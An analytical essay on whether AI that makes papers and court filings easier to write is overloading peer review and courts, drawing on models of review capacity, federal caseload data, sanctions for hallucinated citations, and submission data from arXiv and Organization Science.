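Making research easier to produce can harm review even if the number of authors doesn't grow. In *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only its scope, or how ambitious it is. Broader projects can be more valuable but take longer to review. The editor announces how closely reviewers will examine projects of each scope, and tries to verify as much knowledge as possible in the time reviewers give. Reviewers are volunteers who give more time when they expect each hour to contribute more to science. AI makes research easier to produce but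 doesn't make it easier for reviewers to give their time.

Scope works as a signal because a broad project takes effort. The editor wants to treat strong and weak research differently, but a weaker researcher will keep to a modest project only if

extra benefit from the treatment of broad projects ≤ extra cost of producing one.

Suppose being treated like a stronger researcher is worth ten hours of work to a weaker one, but the broader project this requires takes 15 more hours to produce. The weaker researcher then has no reason to imitate the stronger one. If AI cuts the extra work to 1.5 hours, imitation becomes worthwhile. The editor can demand projects so broad that imitation again takes more work than it is worth, but reviewers then have to examine all the added material. Alternatively, the editor can treat different projects more alike, which sends more of the reviewers' time to weak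 research. Achim proves that if the editor keeps a fixed gap in treatment, the reviewing time required eventually exceeds any limit.

The main result is that once research becomes easy enough to produce, making it easier still can no longer increase verified knowledge or the time reviewers volunteer, and may reduce both. This holds even when the editor always chooses the best available rule. Each hour of review verifies less, so reviewers volunteer fewer hours, which reduces the total further. The decline may stop if the editor ends up treating all researchers alike. It continues only if strong and weak research benefit from different kinds of review, so that treating them differently remains worthwhile.

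The result would reverse if the editor could observe quality directly. A weaker researcher would gain nothing from a broader project, and the editor could send reviewers where their time was most productive. Making research easier to produce would then only make more of it worth undertaking, so verified knowledge and reviewing time would rise or stay level.

The theorem does not establish how little time and money it must take to produce research before the decline starts, so it cannot show whether science has reached that point. It leaves out growth in submissions, which would add to the load, and its main comparison holds review technology fixed. Achim shows separately that better tools for checking research, or better early information about its quality, would increase verified knowledge. A decline would not necessarily leave society worse off, because researchers would also save time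 and money.

The evidence that reviewers are withdrawing is mixed. Achim cites data from a large submission system in which reviewers accepted 43 percent of invitations in 2018 and 22 percent in 2024. But invitations more than doubled, so total acceptances probably held steady or rose. The figures fit growing demand for reviews better than a falling supply. Most of that period also came before ChatGPT.

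### Can AI add enough capacity?

AI can help the receiver as well as the sender, by taking over routine checks or removing weak submissions before a person sees them. Bichler and Gopal derive a condition for whether this shortens the wait:

capacity gained + submissions newly screened out > extra submissions that reach reviewers.

Suppose reviewers can handle 200 papers a month and receive 150, leaving a gap of 50 between capacity and arrivals. AI takes over enough routine checking to cut the time per paper by 20 percent, which raises capacity to 250, and it screens out ten of the existing papers. Together, these changes widen the gap by 60, to 110. If easier writing then adds 70 papers that pass the screen, reviewers receive 210 and the gap shrinks to 40. The queue formula gives a wait 25 percent longer than the original, even though every paper takes less time to review.

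How much a screen helps also depends on which papers it can detect. Bichler and Gopal distinguish flawed papers, such as those with invented results, from papers that are correct but unimportant. Checks for errors remove only the flawed ones. If reviewers receive 80 unimportant papers for every 20 flawed ones, catching an additional 1% of the unimportant papers saves four times as much reviewing as catching an additional 1% of the flawed ones. The difference is larger still if the people producing unimportant papers are more easily discouraged.

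The condition is little more than arithmetic, so it is hard to dispute, but the basic model behind it favors AI by assuming that screening never rejects good work by mistake. A tool that did could shorten the queue while making the journal's decisions worse. The model also assumes a fixed supply of reviewers' time, which is reasonable for a sudden surge but less so over several years.

Under Kuhle's stricter condition, readers start checking a wider range of authors again only if the time needed to check a paper falls by a larger percentage than the cost of writing one. If writing costs fell by 90 percent, checking time would have to fall by more than 90 percent. This follows from Kuhle's assumption that halving the cost of writing doubles the number of papers, an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.7, an 80 percent fall in checking time would keep the load steady after the same fall in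 writing costs. Neither model rules out AI improving that quickly at assessment.

### Conditions for overload

Overload begins when assessing what arrives takes more hours than the receiver has, after counting any help from AI. The models suggest five conditions that make this likely:

1. The effort of submitting used to keep many people out, and it has now fallen below what they expect to gain.
2. Someone has to assess each submission individually, and the time this takes falls by less than the volume grows.
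3. The receiver was already close to full capacity and cannot quickly add competent assessors.
4. Failure costs the sender little, so people can try repeatedly or send many submissions at once.
5. Weak submissions look like strong ones until somebody reads them closely.

The second condition determines whether the load rises at all, and the third determines how much of a rise the receiver can absorb. The first and fourth determine how many submissions arrive. The fifth makes it harder to reduce the load without turning away good work. Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk in public services such as court claims and tax returns, where successful applicants can gain a lot of money but complicated requirements have held down demand.

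## Are courts receiving more cases because of AI?

Courts can receive many AI-written documents without receiving any extra cases. If a tenant who would have sued over a $900 deposit anyway uses a chatbot to draft the complaint, the number of cases stays the same. AI adds a case only if the tenant would otherwise have given up. Researchers therefore have to measure the use of AI in filings separately from the number of filings, and then work out how many of the extra cases AI caused.

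### How many complaints people write with AI

*Detection Objection*, a Stanford University study from November 2026, examined complaints (the documents that open civil cases) filed in four American state courts. The researchers used AI detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote a text. These work poorly on legal writing because it has a narrow vocabulary and repeats many standard passages. A detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings, according to the researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*.

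To calibrate the detectors, the researchers needed filings that certainly involved AI. They found them through legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of cases in which judges admonish someone for citing fictitious decisions. AI systems sometimes invent such citations, which is called hallucination. The researchers then estimated how many new complaints resembled these filings more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, the share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives a similar figure for San Francisco and notes that the study left out debt-collection cases.

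The researchers call their estimates conservative. People who cite invented cases have probably used AI carelessly, so the method may miss complaints by people who edited their AI drafts well.

The share is lower in federal courts, though the method differs. For *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran a commercial AI detector on 200 random complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, then 1 percent in 2023, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. With 200 complaints a year, the last figure could plausibly be from 13 to 24 percent. The sample included lawyers' complaints, and probably overrepresented them, although Gizmodo reported the 18 percent as a share of filings by people without lawyers.

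In Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, critics object that detectors wrongly flag people who write in a second language and miss paraphrased AI text. Only one document from before 2023 was flagged, which suggests that false alarms were rare in this sample. Missed AI text is harder to rule out and would make the true share higher.

### Self-represented cases in federal courts

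If AI brings new people to court, the increase should appear first among people who represent themselves (pro se litigants). For nearly two decades, they took part in about 11 percent of federal civil cases, not counting prisoners' cases. Shah and Levy found that the share was still 11.4 percent in fiscal year 2023, which ended that September, but rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025.

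Total caseloads grew much less. Federal courts received about 14 percent more civil cases in 2025 than in an average year between 2005 and 2022, and self-represented cases accounted for 59 percent of the increase. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that cases with lawyers on both sides grew 21 percent between 2022 and 2025, but in 2025 were still 3 percent below their 2019 level.

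### Did AI cause the increase?

Two details make AI a likely cause. Almost all of the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. In all but six states, self-represented cases in 2025 exceeded the highest number in any year from 2005 to 2022, so a local change in policy cannot explain the increase.

The increase was also largest in cases where the plaintiff has to write a lot. According to Zhang and colleagues, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 26 to 38 percent in civil rights cases, but only from 2.9 to 3.4 percent in intellectual property cases, which need sustained expertise.

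Zhang and colleagues also compared these cases with prisoners' cases in the same 89 federal districts, which removes the effect of anything that changed for both groups, such as filing fees or the way clerks record cases. Between 2022 and 2025, the self-represented share rose 6.6 percentage points more among other litigants than among prisoners, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group because about nine in ten already represent themselves, which leaves little room for an increase, and because Congress has placed special limits on their suits. The share among prisoners also fell slightly, which widened the gap.

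Other causes played some part. During a surge in immigration enforcement in 2025, many detained immigrants petitioned federal courts for release. By a rough calculation from Zhang and colleagues' figures, immigration cases account for about 2,200 of the extra self-represented cases a year, or around an eighth of the total increase. Civil rights cases account for about half. Lawyers also filed more civil rights cases, so something other than easier drafting may have contributed to the rise in those cases.

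Signs of AI in the text of complaints also account for only part of the increase. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for such signs in 12,842 self-represented complaints, including uniform sentence lengths and words that chatbots favour. After subtracting the share that already looked this way before ChatGPT, the paper found them in 9.8 percent of complaints, or 13.9 percent of those not written on a standard form. Yet self-represented plaintiffs filed 55 percent more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release than before, so about 35 percent of their later filings were extra. Either AI caused less than half of the increase, or the method misses most AI use, including by people who ask a chatbot whether they have a case and then write the complaint themselves. The second explanation seems more likely, since the method was designed to catch only obvious cases, but the data aren't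 enough to be sure.

### State courts and other countries

State courts handle more than 90 percent of American civil cases, and the evidence of growth there is weaker. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* cites national figures in which civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, driven by contract disputes. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, which compiles the figures, told Law360 that court administrators do not know for certain whether AI is responsible. AI's role is doubtful because the self-represented share in federal courts had barely changed by 2023. State courts also usually count debt-collection suits, which companies file in bulk, as contract cases.

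Zhang and colleagues found no increase in small claims cases in California. Litigants there fill in a one-page form and cannot bring a lawyer, so drafting was never much of an obstacle. This fits the view that AI adds cases mainly where writing used to keep people out, and it counts against the idea that Americans have simply become more eager to sue. A tenant suing over a $900 deposit, who would normally go to small claims court, may therefore gain less from a chatbot than someone with a federal civil rights claim.

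Sir Geoffrey Vos, England's most senior civil judge, expects "many more civil claims" because AI can turn a pile of documents into an arguable claim for free. The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, quotes this prediction alongside lawyers' accounts of AI-written claims and correspondence. Those accounts are evidence that AI is being used in English litigation, but we can't tell from them whether people have brought more cases.

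### More paperwork in each case

AI could also add to a court's work if litigants file more in each case. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record every motion, response, order and hearing in a case. Before AI, the average self-represented case had 16.9 entries in its first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, it had 23.3, an increase of 38 percent. The number of these cases also nearly doubled, so their total entries per court rose 158 percent.

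Most of the increase per case came from simpler types of lawsuit, such as civil rights and employment discrimination. Cases with lawyers also generated 23 percent more entries, perhaps because lawyers use AI too or have to answer more motions.

Docket entries are a crude measure of work because a two-line scheduling order counts as much as a long motion. Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal has described a growing number of submissions that are "unduly lengthy and verbose" and hard to understand, and suspects that AI wrote some of them. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI cited a median of 6.0 legal authorities per 1,000 words, compared with 4.0 in complaints filed before ChatGPT. A judge or opponent may have to check each citation.

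Despite the extra paperwork, federal courts resolved about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days for cases filed in 2023–2025 as for those filed before the pandemic. Judges may have had spare capacity, worked longer hours or spent less time on each filing. The last possibility is the most worrying because it could mean that judges are keeping up by reading less carefully.

### How much of the growth is latent demand?

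Zhang and colleagues model a person who can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the claim. Going alone is the best choice when the claim is worth more than

cost of drafting / chance of winning alone,

but less than

(lawyer's fee − cost of drafting) / (chance with a lawyer − chance alone).

Suppose a lawyer charges $5,000 and wins 60 percent of the time, while a person acting alone wins 30 percent of the time and spends $1,500 worth of effort on drafting. People then represent themselves if their claim is worth between $5,000 and about $11,700. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $150, the range widens to between $500 and about $16,200.

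The claims worth $500 to $5,000 are latent demand, because nobody would have filed them before AI. Those worth $11,700 to $16,200 would have reached court anyway, with a lawyer. These claimants now represent themselves, which saves them money but halves their chance of winning.

In the federal data, most of the added self-represented filings seem to be new claims rather than cases lawyers would otherwise have filed. Cohen-Sasson found about 2,270 more self-represented filings per quarter after ChatGPT's release and about 1,020 fewer represented ones. Even if people filed all of those 1,020 cases themselves, more than half of the increase would be new claims, assuming lawyers' filings would otherwise have stayed level. American households also spent more on legal services in 2025 than the 2010s trend would predict, although spending had already risen above that trend in 2021.

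It is less clear that AI is reaching the people with the greatest unmet need. Federal courts charge $405 to file a civil case, but people who cannot afford it can ask for a waiver. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42 percent before ChatGPT's release to 36 percent after it. By a rough calculation, about three-quarters of the extra filings came from people without a waiver. Many of them may still be unable to afford a lawyer, who can cost many times the filing fee.

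Prolific litigants don't explain the growth either. Among the free-form complaints Cohen-Sasson studied, 79 percent of those with signs of AI came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 percent of the others.

### How AI-assisted litigants fare

The evidence on outcomes is mixed. In Cohen-Sasson's sample of finished cases, courts dismissed 61 percent of the complaints with signs of AI and 54 percent of those without. Cases with signs of AI also ended more often before the defendant had answered. Plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of the judgments in these cases and 8.4 percent in the others, but with only 47 judgments in the cases with signs of AI, this difference could easily be chance.

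These figures don't show that using AI harms a case. People who turn to AI may have weaker claims or less experience, and quick dismissals make up too large a share of the recent cases that have finished. Shah and Levy dealt with the second problem by comparing outcomes within the same 180-day window for every case. Among all self-represented cases that ended in that time, judges dismissed about 60 percent before AI and 63 percent afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, and outright wins stayed below 1 percent.

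Quarterly settlements rose from about 390 to over 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500, so both more than doubled. If the new cases had been much weaker than the old ones, dismissals should have risen proportionally more than settlements. More people are therefore getting something by going to court, even if their individual chances haven't improved. But a settlement does not prove that a claim had merit, because a defendant may pay a small sum to avoid a larger legal bill.

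Most self-represented plaintiffs were losing long before AI. Gizmodo cites a New York Times figure that 96 percent of them lost from 1998 to 2017. Even a plaintiff who loses can benefit from having a judge consider the claim, but only if the judge has time to do so. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) describes Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, carefully reading stacks of filings from people without lawyers. Many cannot afford a lawyer, while others have cases too weak or too small to interest one, and an outsider may not be able to tell which is which.

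Opponents bear some of the burden too. One English family lawyer told the Law Gazette that checking a list of false citations from ChatGPT "wastes so much time". *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports that lawyers for American mortgage companies have noticed fabricated citations and long-discredited arguments in a wave of self-represented suits. In Canada, the law professor Amy Salyzyn has heard from judges and tribunal members that AI adds significantly to their work. These accounts are good evidence that the problem is real, but they may overrepresent bad filings, because people remember the worst ones and rarely contact a reporter about a clear complaint that AI helped to write.

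### The earlier flood of debt-collection suits

Courts faced mass filing long before chatbots. Consumer debt collectors file standardised suits in bulk, and many defendants never respond. The court can then enter a default judgment, so the plaintiff wins without a contest. American courts review millions of these judgments each year, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026).

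Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted a default judgment. In 4 percent, or about eight cases, they found defects so serious that the company suing should not have won. Another 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award, and 32 percent had errors that the company should have corrected first. One court's cases can't establish a national error rate, but they show how a court can get through many cases and still fail the people being sued.

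The recent growth in federal cases differs because individuals are bringing the suits, often against companies or public bodies that have lawyers. Those defendants usually respond, so each case creates more work, but bad claims are also less likely to succeed unnoticed. Debt collectors can use AI as well, but the Stanford study's headline figures leave out debt cases, so it cannot show whether they do. If drafting becomes cheaper for collectors too, their extra suits may be harder to notice than an individual's rambling complaint, because collectors' paperwork already looks professional and few defendants challenge it.

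### How courts have responded

Judges have mostly dealt with AI one case at a time. Their best-known response is to punish people who cite invented cases. Charlotin's database listed more than 1,200 instances worldwide by April 2026, about 800 of them in American courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). An earlier count, cited in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, was 712, with about 90 percent of the decisions dating from 2025. The database covers errors that judges noticed and wrote about, not all AI-written filings, so it grows when judges check more carefully as well as when people make more mistakes.

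Penalties vary widely. A federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. A Los Angeles judge ordered a lawyer who had cited nonexistent cases to pay $999.99, one cent below the amount that requires a report to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. Judges in New York have avoided large fines for people without lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). This leniency is understandable, but it means that fines do least to deter people without lawyers, the group whose filings have grown most.

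In June 2026, Florida's Supreme Court adopted a rule requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, or face sanctions (LaGrone, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). In September, a Florida appeals court warned that busy courts could "drown in a flood of filings" and said it might refer a family lawyer to the bar for discipline. The lawyer denied using AI to write court filings (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). The court found the motion frivolous and late without needing to decide whether the lawyer had used AI.

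In November, the same appeals court banned a disbarred lawyer from filing on his own behalf in his case. He had sent a trial court more than 70 documents since April 2025, many of them written with AI, according to Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*. The clerk must now reject anything he files unless a lawyer in good standing has signed it. A ban like this can stop one persistent person, but only after the court has dealt with dozens of documents, and it does little about thousands of people who each file one case.

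In an October 2026 ruling, Justice Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal wrote that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" for irrelevant AI-generated submissions and will not always have time to explain why an argument is baseless. Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, reports that the ruling did not identify any specific AI error in the case. Griffin's warning concerned the volume and relevance of submissions, which certification rules barely address, since an accurate citation can still be irrelevant to the dispute. Page limits would help more with long submissions, but they would not stop someone from filing many short ones, and a person with a complicated but valid claim might struggle to fit it in.

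Sanctions have shown little sign so far of reducing the number of false citations. Charlotin told OPB that the rate was still increasing, with ten cases from ten different courts on one day. Sanctions may still be having an effect, because AI use has also grown quickly and the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations may have fallen. To find out, researchers would need to know how many AI-assisted filings contain no errors, or compare similar courts with and without a rule.

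Checking citations automatically may be more practical than punishing people afterwards. According to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, software can catch nonexistent cases and mismatched names by looking them up in a database. Catching other errors, such as a false account of what a real case decided, requires access to the opinion. A clerk's office could run the simpler check the day a document arrives and return any document with errors for correction before a judge spends time on it.

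## What has AI done to the volume and quality of scientific papers?

Submissions of scientific papers have grown much faster than federal court cases. Monthly submissions to the paper archive arXiv nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to arXiv's own counts in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). In September 2016, arXiv received 9,869. Its staff and volunteer moderators also had almost 9,000 support tickets to handle in September 2026. ArXiv then limited how many papers each author may submit, but submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

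### How much of the growth came before AI?

By a rough calculation, arXiv's submissions grew about 10 percent a year from 2016 to 2024 and 40 percent a year from 2024 to 2026. At the earlier rate, about 24,700 papers would have arrived in September 2026, so the earlier trend accounts for only about a fifth of the increase since 2024. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, already expected fast growth in 2022, when he predicted that it would reach 3 million articles in about four and a half years. It reached that total in four years (Open Access Tracking Project, 2026).

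Most of the acceleration is recent. Annual totals cited by Achim rose only 14 percent between 2024 and 2025, from 248,823 to 284,486, but the September 2026 total was 70 percent above the monthly average for 2025. ChatGPT had been available for three years by the end of 2025, so help with writing alone is unlikely to explain the jump. AI agents that can also write code and run analyses are a more plausible cause, although the timing doesn't prove it. Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026), and some of that growth must reflect interest in AI as a subject.

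The large publishers report a similar surge. Achim cites company figures showing that submissions to Elsevier rose about 20 percent, from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. Springer Nature's rose more than 30 percent, to 3.1 million. By contrast, the number of scientific publications grew 4 to 6 percent a year over much of the twentieth century. Publishers count submissions rather than distinct papers, so a paper rejected by three journals and accepted by a fourth can count four times. Some of the growth may therefore come from authors sending the same work to more journals.

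The number of published articles has grown much more slowly than submissions. Springer Nature handled 2.3 million submissions and published 482,000 articles in 2024, according to Knowledgespeak's *Springer Nature reports growth in open access and AI-powered publishing enhancements*. Its published articles rose by just over 12 percent in 2025, according to Research Information's *Springer Nature reports “strong” 2025 growth in full-year results* (2026). Submissions rose by roughly 800,000 that year, but published articles rose by only about 58,000. Some papers were still under review at the end of the year, but editors must have turned down most of the rest.

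### Reviewers were already scarce

Editors had trouble finding reviewers long before ChatGPT. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals in which about 56 percent of invitations led to a completed review in 2003, but only 37 percent did in 2015. To get two reviews, an editor had to send between three and four invitations on average in 2003 and between five and six in 2015.

The data showing that reviewers' acceptance rates halved between 2018 and 2024 came from a different set of journals. At the lower rate, an editor has to send about nine invitations to find two willing reviewers, up from fewer than five. Each refusal also delays the paper, because the editor has to wait for an answer before asking somebody else. The recent surge in submissions has therefore reached journals that had little spare capacity.

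### What one journal received

The most detailed evidence from inside a journal comes from *More Versus Better* (2026), by Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, who are editors at *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. They analysed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. Their data include papers that editors rejected, which studies of published articles miss.

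The researchers ran each abstract through Pangram, an AI detector that estimates, from 0 to 100 percent, how much AI contributed to the writing. They also tested 230 full manuscripts and found that, on average, the abstract's score was a reasonable guide to the rest of the paper, though it could be far off for an individual manuscript.

The journal received 42 percent more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. Gartenberg and colleagues treat the earlier period as pre-ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was available for about half of it, so the comparison may understate the increase. The pandemic had earlier raised submissions by 20 percent.

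Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the growth to AI because papers scoring under 15 percent became less common while every other group grew. This doesn't follow, because the same pattern could appear if AI caused none of the growth. Suppose submissions would have risen from 100 to 142 without AI, but 60 of those 142 papers were written with it. The journal would receive 82 papers that looked human-written, down from 100, and 60 that didn't, so all of the growth would appear to come from AI.

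A comparison between business schools gives better evidence. In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by how much they published in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. The researchers matched 48 schools that had responded strongly to the ranking with 48 that had responded less but had published similar amounts beforehand. After ChatGPT's release, submissions from the responsive schools rose by about one paper per school per year relative to the others, and the whole difference came from papers with AI scores above 15 percent. The difference shrank by a third when the researchers left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong. AI therefore seems to have added papers where careers depend most on publication counts, but the measure of these incentives is crude and the effect accounts for only a small part of the journal's growth.

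In Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III*, the same researchers explain why universities rely on publication counts. Committees have to judge candidates from fields they don't know well, and counts are easy to compare. Counts also used to be a rough sign of quality, since a paper in a top journal took years of work. Journals can make submitting harder, but only universities can reduce the reward for publishing more papers.

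### How AI-written papers fared

Papers with a lot of AI writing did worse at *Organization Science*. The table covers 4,715 papers that were submitted to the journal after ChatGPT's release. An invitation to revise and resubmit is the usual step before acceptance.

| AI score of abstract | Papers | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise | Papers per invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 8 |
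| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 8 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 18 |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 32 |

Light use of AI made no clear difference, since the gap between 11.9 and 13.1 percent could easily be due to chance. Among papers scoring above 30 percent, editors had to read at least twice as many to find one worth revising.

The 3.2 percent figure is probably a little too low. About a third of the papers scoring over 70 percent that went to reviewers had not yet been rejected or invited to revise, presumably because many arrived recently. Among those with a decision, 15 percent were invited to revise, compared with 23 percent of the papers scoring under 15 percent. Most of the difference between the groups therefore arises earlier, when editors decide which papers to send to reviewers.

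Editors have shielded reviewers from much of the extra work. Papers scoring above 30 percent made up a quarter of submissions and a third of desk rejections, but only 18 percent of the papers that went to reviewers. To keep up, the journal increased its deputy editors from 6 to 11 and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. A prestigious journal may be able to recruit that many volunteers once, but journals will compete for the same people if they all try.

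AI's effect on the quality of a paper is harder to determine. Papers with fully AI-written abstracts had a desk-rejection rate about 19 percentage points higher than those with human-written abstracts, even after controlling for readability, author location, editor and date. But among papers by the same author, the AI score had no significant relationship with the decision. People who rely heavily on AI may write weaker papers to begin with. However, the same-author comparison depends on the few people who submitted papers with different scores, so it could miss a real effect. Editors may also have recognised AI prose and marked it down, although Gartenberg and colleagues think this is unlikely for most of the period.

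The writing became harder to read. Average scores on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that gives higher scores to text with shorter words and sentences, fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. AI-written abstracts contained more jargon and more abstract nouns such as "operationalization", but they were also more specific and contained less hedging. Flesch scores don't measure the quality of the research, so the editors' decisions are better evidence of it.

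Reviewers have begun using AI too. By early 2026, more than 30 percent of reviews showed some AI writing. Compared with other reviews of the same paper, and allowing for each reviewer's usual habits, reviews with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data, and were much harder to read. They had no detectable effect on whether the paper was rejected, perhaps because editors ignored them and relied on the other reviews. If so, the journal has fewer usable reviews than its count of completed reviews implies.

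These results come from one management journal, and its place on the Texas list may attract more hopeful submissions than a typical journal gets. Detector errors are a smaller concern for overall trends. In an independent test, Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of human-written samples and missed between 0.5 and 4 percent of AI-written ones, though heavily edited AI text may be harder to catch. A more important limitation is that Pangram only detects AI writing, so a paper will get a low score if AI did the whole analysis but a researcher wrote up the results by hand. The study is therefore evidence about papers with AI prose and doesn't show whether AI improves or harms the research behind them.

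### More papers per researcher, and a misleading polish

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Kusumegi and colleagues compared researchers who adopted language models with others who didn't, using papers posted up to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science). Achim reports that output rose by 24 to 89 percent after adoption, depending on the field and the researcher's characteristics.

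Some researchers may choose to start using AI just when they have a lot of results to write up, which would make the effect look larger than it is. But the data end before AI agents could carry out much of a research project, so the gains in 2026 may be greater. The rise in prolific mathematicians on arXiv is also consistent with more output per author. Even so, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* rightly cautions that the fact that papers are easier to produce does not by itself establish that AI caused the growth in submissions.

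Kusumegi and colleagues also found that more sophisticated writing was associated with a higher chance of later publication in human-written papers, but with a lower chance in papers written with AI.

The negative relationship between polish and quality in AI-assisted papers suggests that people writing weaker papers lean on AI more heavily. If AI had only given everyone good prose, polish would not predict quality at all. Gartenberg and colleagues also suspect heavier AI use in weaker papers at their journal, where authors may hope that fluent text will make up for thin work. Editors can use this pattern only if they know which papers involved AI. Otherwise, the positive relationship in other papers partly cancels out the negative one, and a polished abstract is a poor guide to what deserves a reviewer's time.

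### Invented references and thin papers

Fabricated references are the easiest fault to count. The Next Web describes a study that found them in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that another study, co-authored by Ginsparg, found nearly 150,000 such references in posted papers.

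Papers with false references have increased steeply, but they make up only one in 277, so rejecting all of them would hardly reduce reviewers' work. Rejecting them is still worthwhile because other authors can copy the false references into their own papers.

Papers that contain no glaring error but add little to knowledge probably take up far more time. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv has received more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more salami papers, which divide one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other people's good papers can wait days or weeks.

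Some of these papers take an expert to recognise. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2026 panel of statistics and medical journal editors. One editor, Minge Xie, recalled a submission whose authors disclosed that AI had generated its design and simulation. It looked complete but lacked depth. Another editor, Paul Albert, had seen more papers whose parts didn't fit together, but couldn't tell whether AI was the reason.

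### Who benefits

Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, told the panel that AI helps researchers who write in a second language edit their papers and find earlier work. At *Organization Science*, however, teams based entirely in countries where English isn't the main language had a desk-rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, and AI writing did not narrow the gap.

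Teams from non-English-speaking countries did better once their papers reached reviewers. At that stage, heavy AI use was associated with more rejections only for teams from English-speaking countries. AI may have replaced good prose for those teams and poor prose for the others, but this is only a guess, because the study measures where authors work rather than their first language.

Acceptance rates also don't measure some benefits. A researcher who no longer has to pay a translator is better off even if the paper's chance of acceptance stays the same, and someone who would never have attempted a paper in English can now submit one.

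Faster research is also a benefit, though authors don't keep all the time they save. In a survey that Achim cites, 46 percent of scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Journals should welcome this kind of rebound, because errors that authors catch never reach reviewers.

AI has also produced important results. In 2026, it helped settle several famous open problems in mathematics, including the Jacobian conjecture, an old question in algebra. A counterexample found with AI showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

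### Too many weak papers, or too many good ones?

Suppose reviewers in a field can assess 100 papers a month and 200 arrive. If half are weak, a good editor can desk-reject those, and reviewers can handle the rest. If 190 are sound, even perfect desk rejection leaves reviewers with 90 more papers than they can assess. The field then needs more reviewers, faster ways of checking papers, or a way to decide which sound papers deserve close attention. Rejecting the surplus would only send many of those papers to other journals.

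*Organization Science* seems closer to the case with many weak papers, since editors rejected most of the heavily AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers. But the 771 papers with scores between 15 and 30 percent did as well as the human-written ones. If some of them exist only because AI saved their authors time, better filtering won't and shouldn't remove them.

Springer Nature's figures suggest that the extra submissions varied in quality. The publisher accepted enough papers to increase its output by 12 percent in a year, so at least some of the extra submissions met its editors' standards. However, the number of articles in its fully open access journals grew by around 25 percent. Such journals usually charge authors for each published article, which gives the publisher a reason to accept more. The rise in published articles is therefore weak evidence that sound research grew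 by the same amount.

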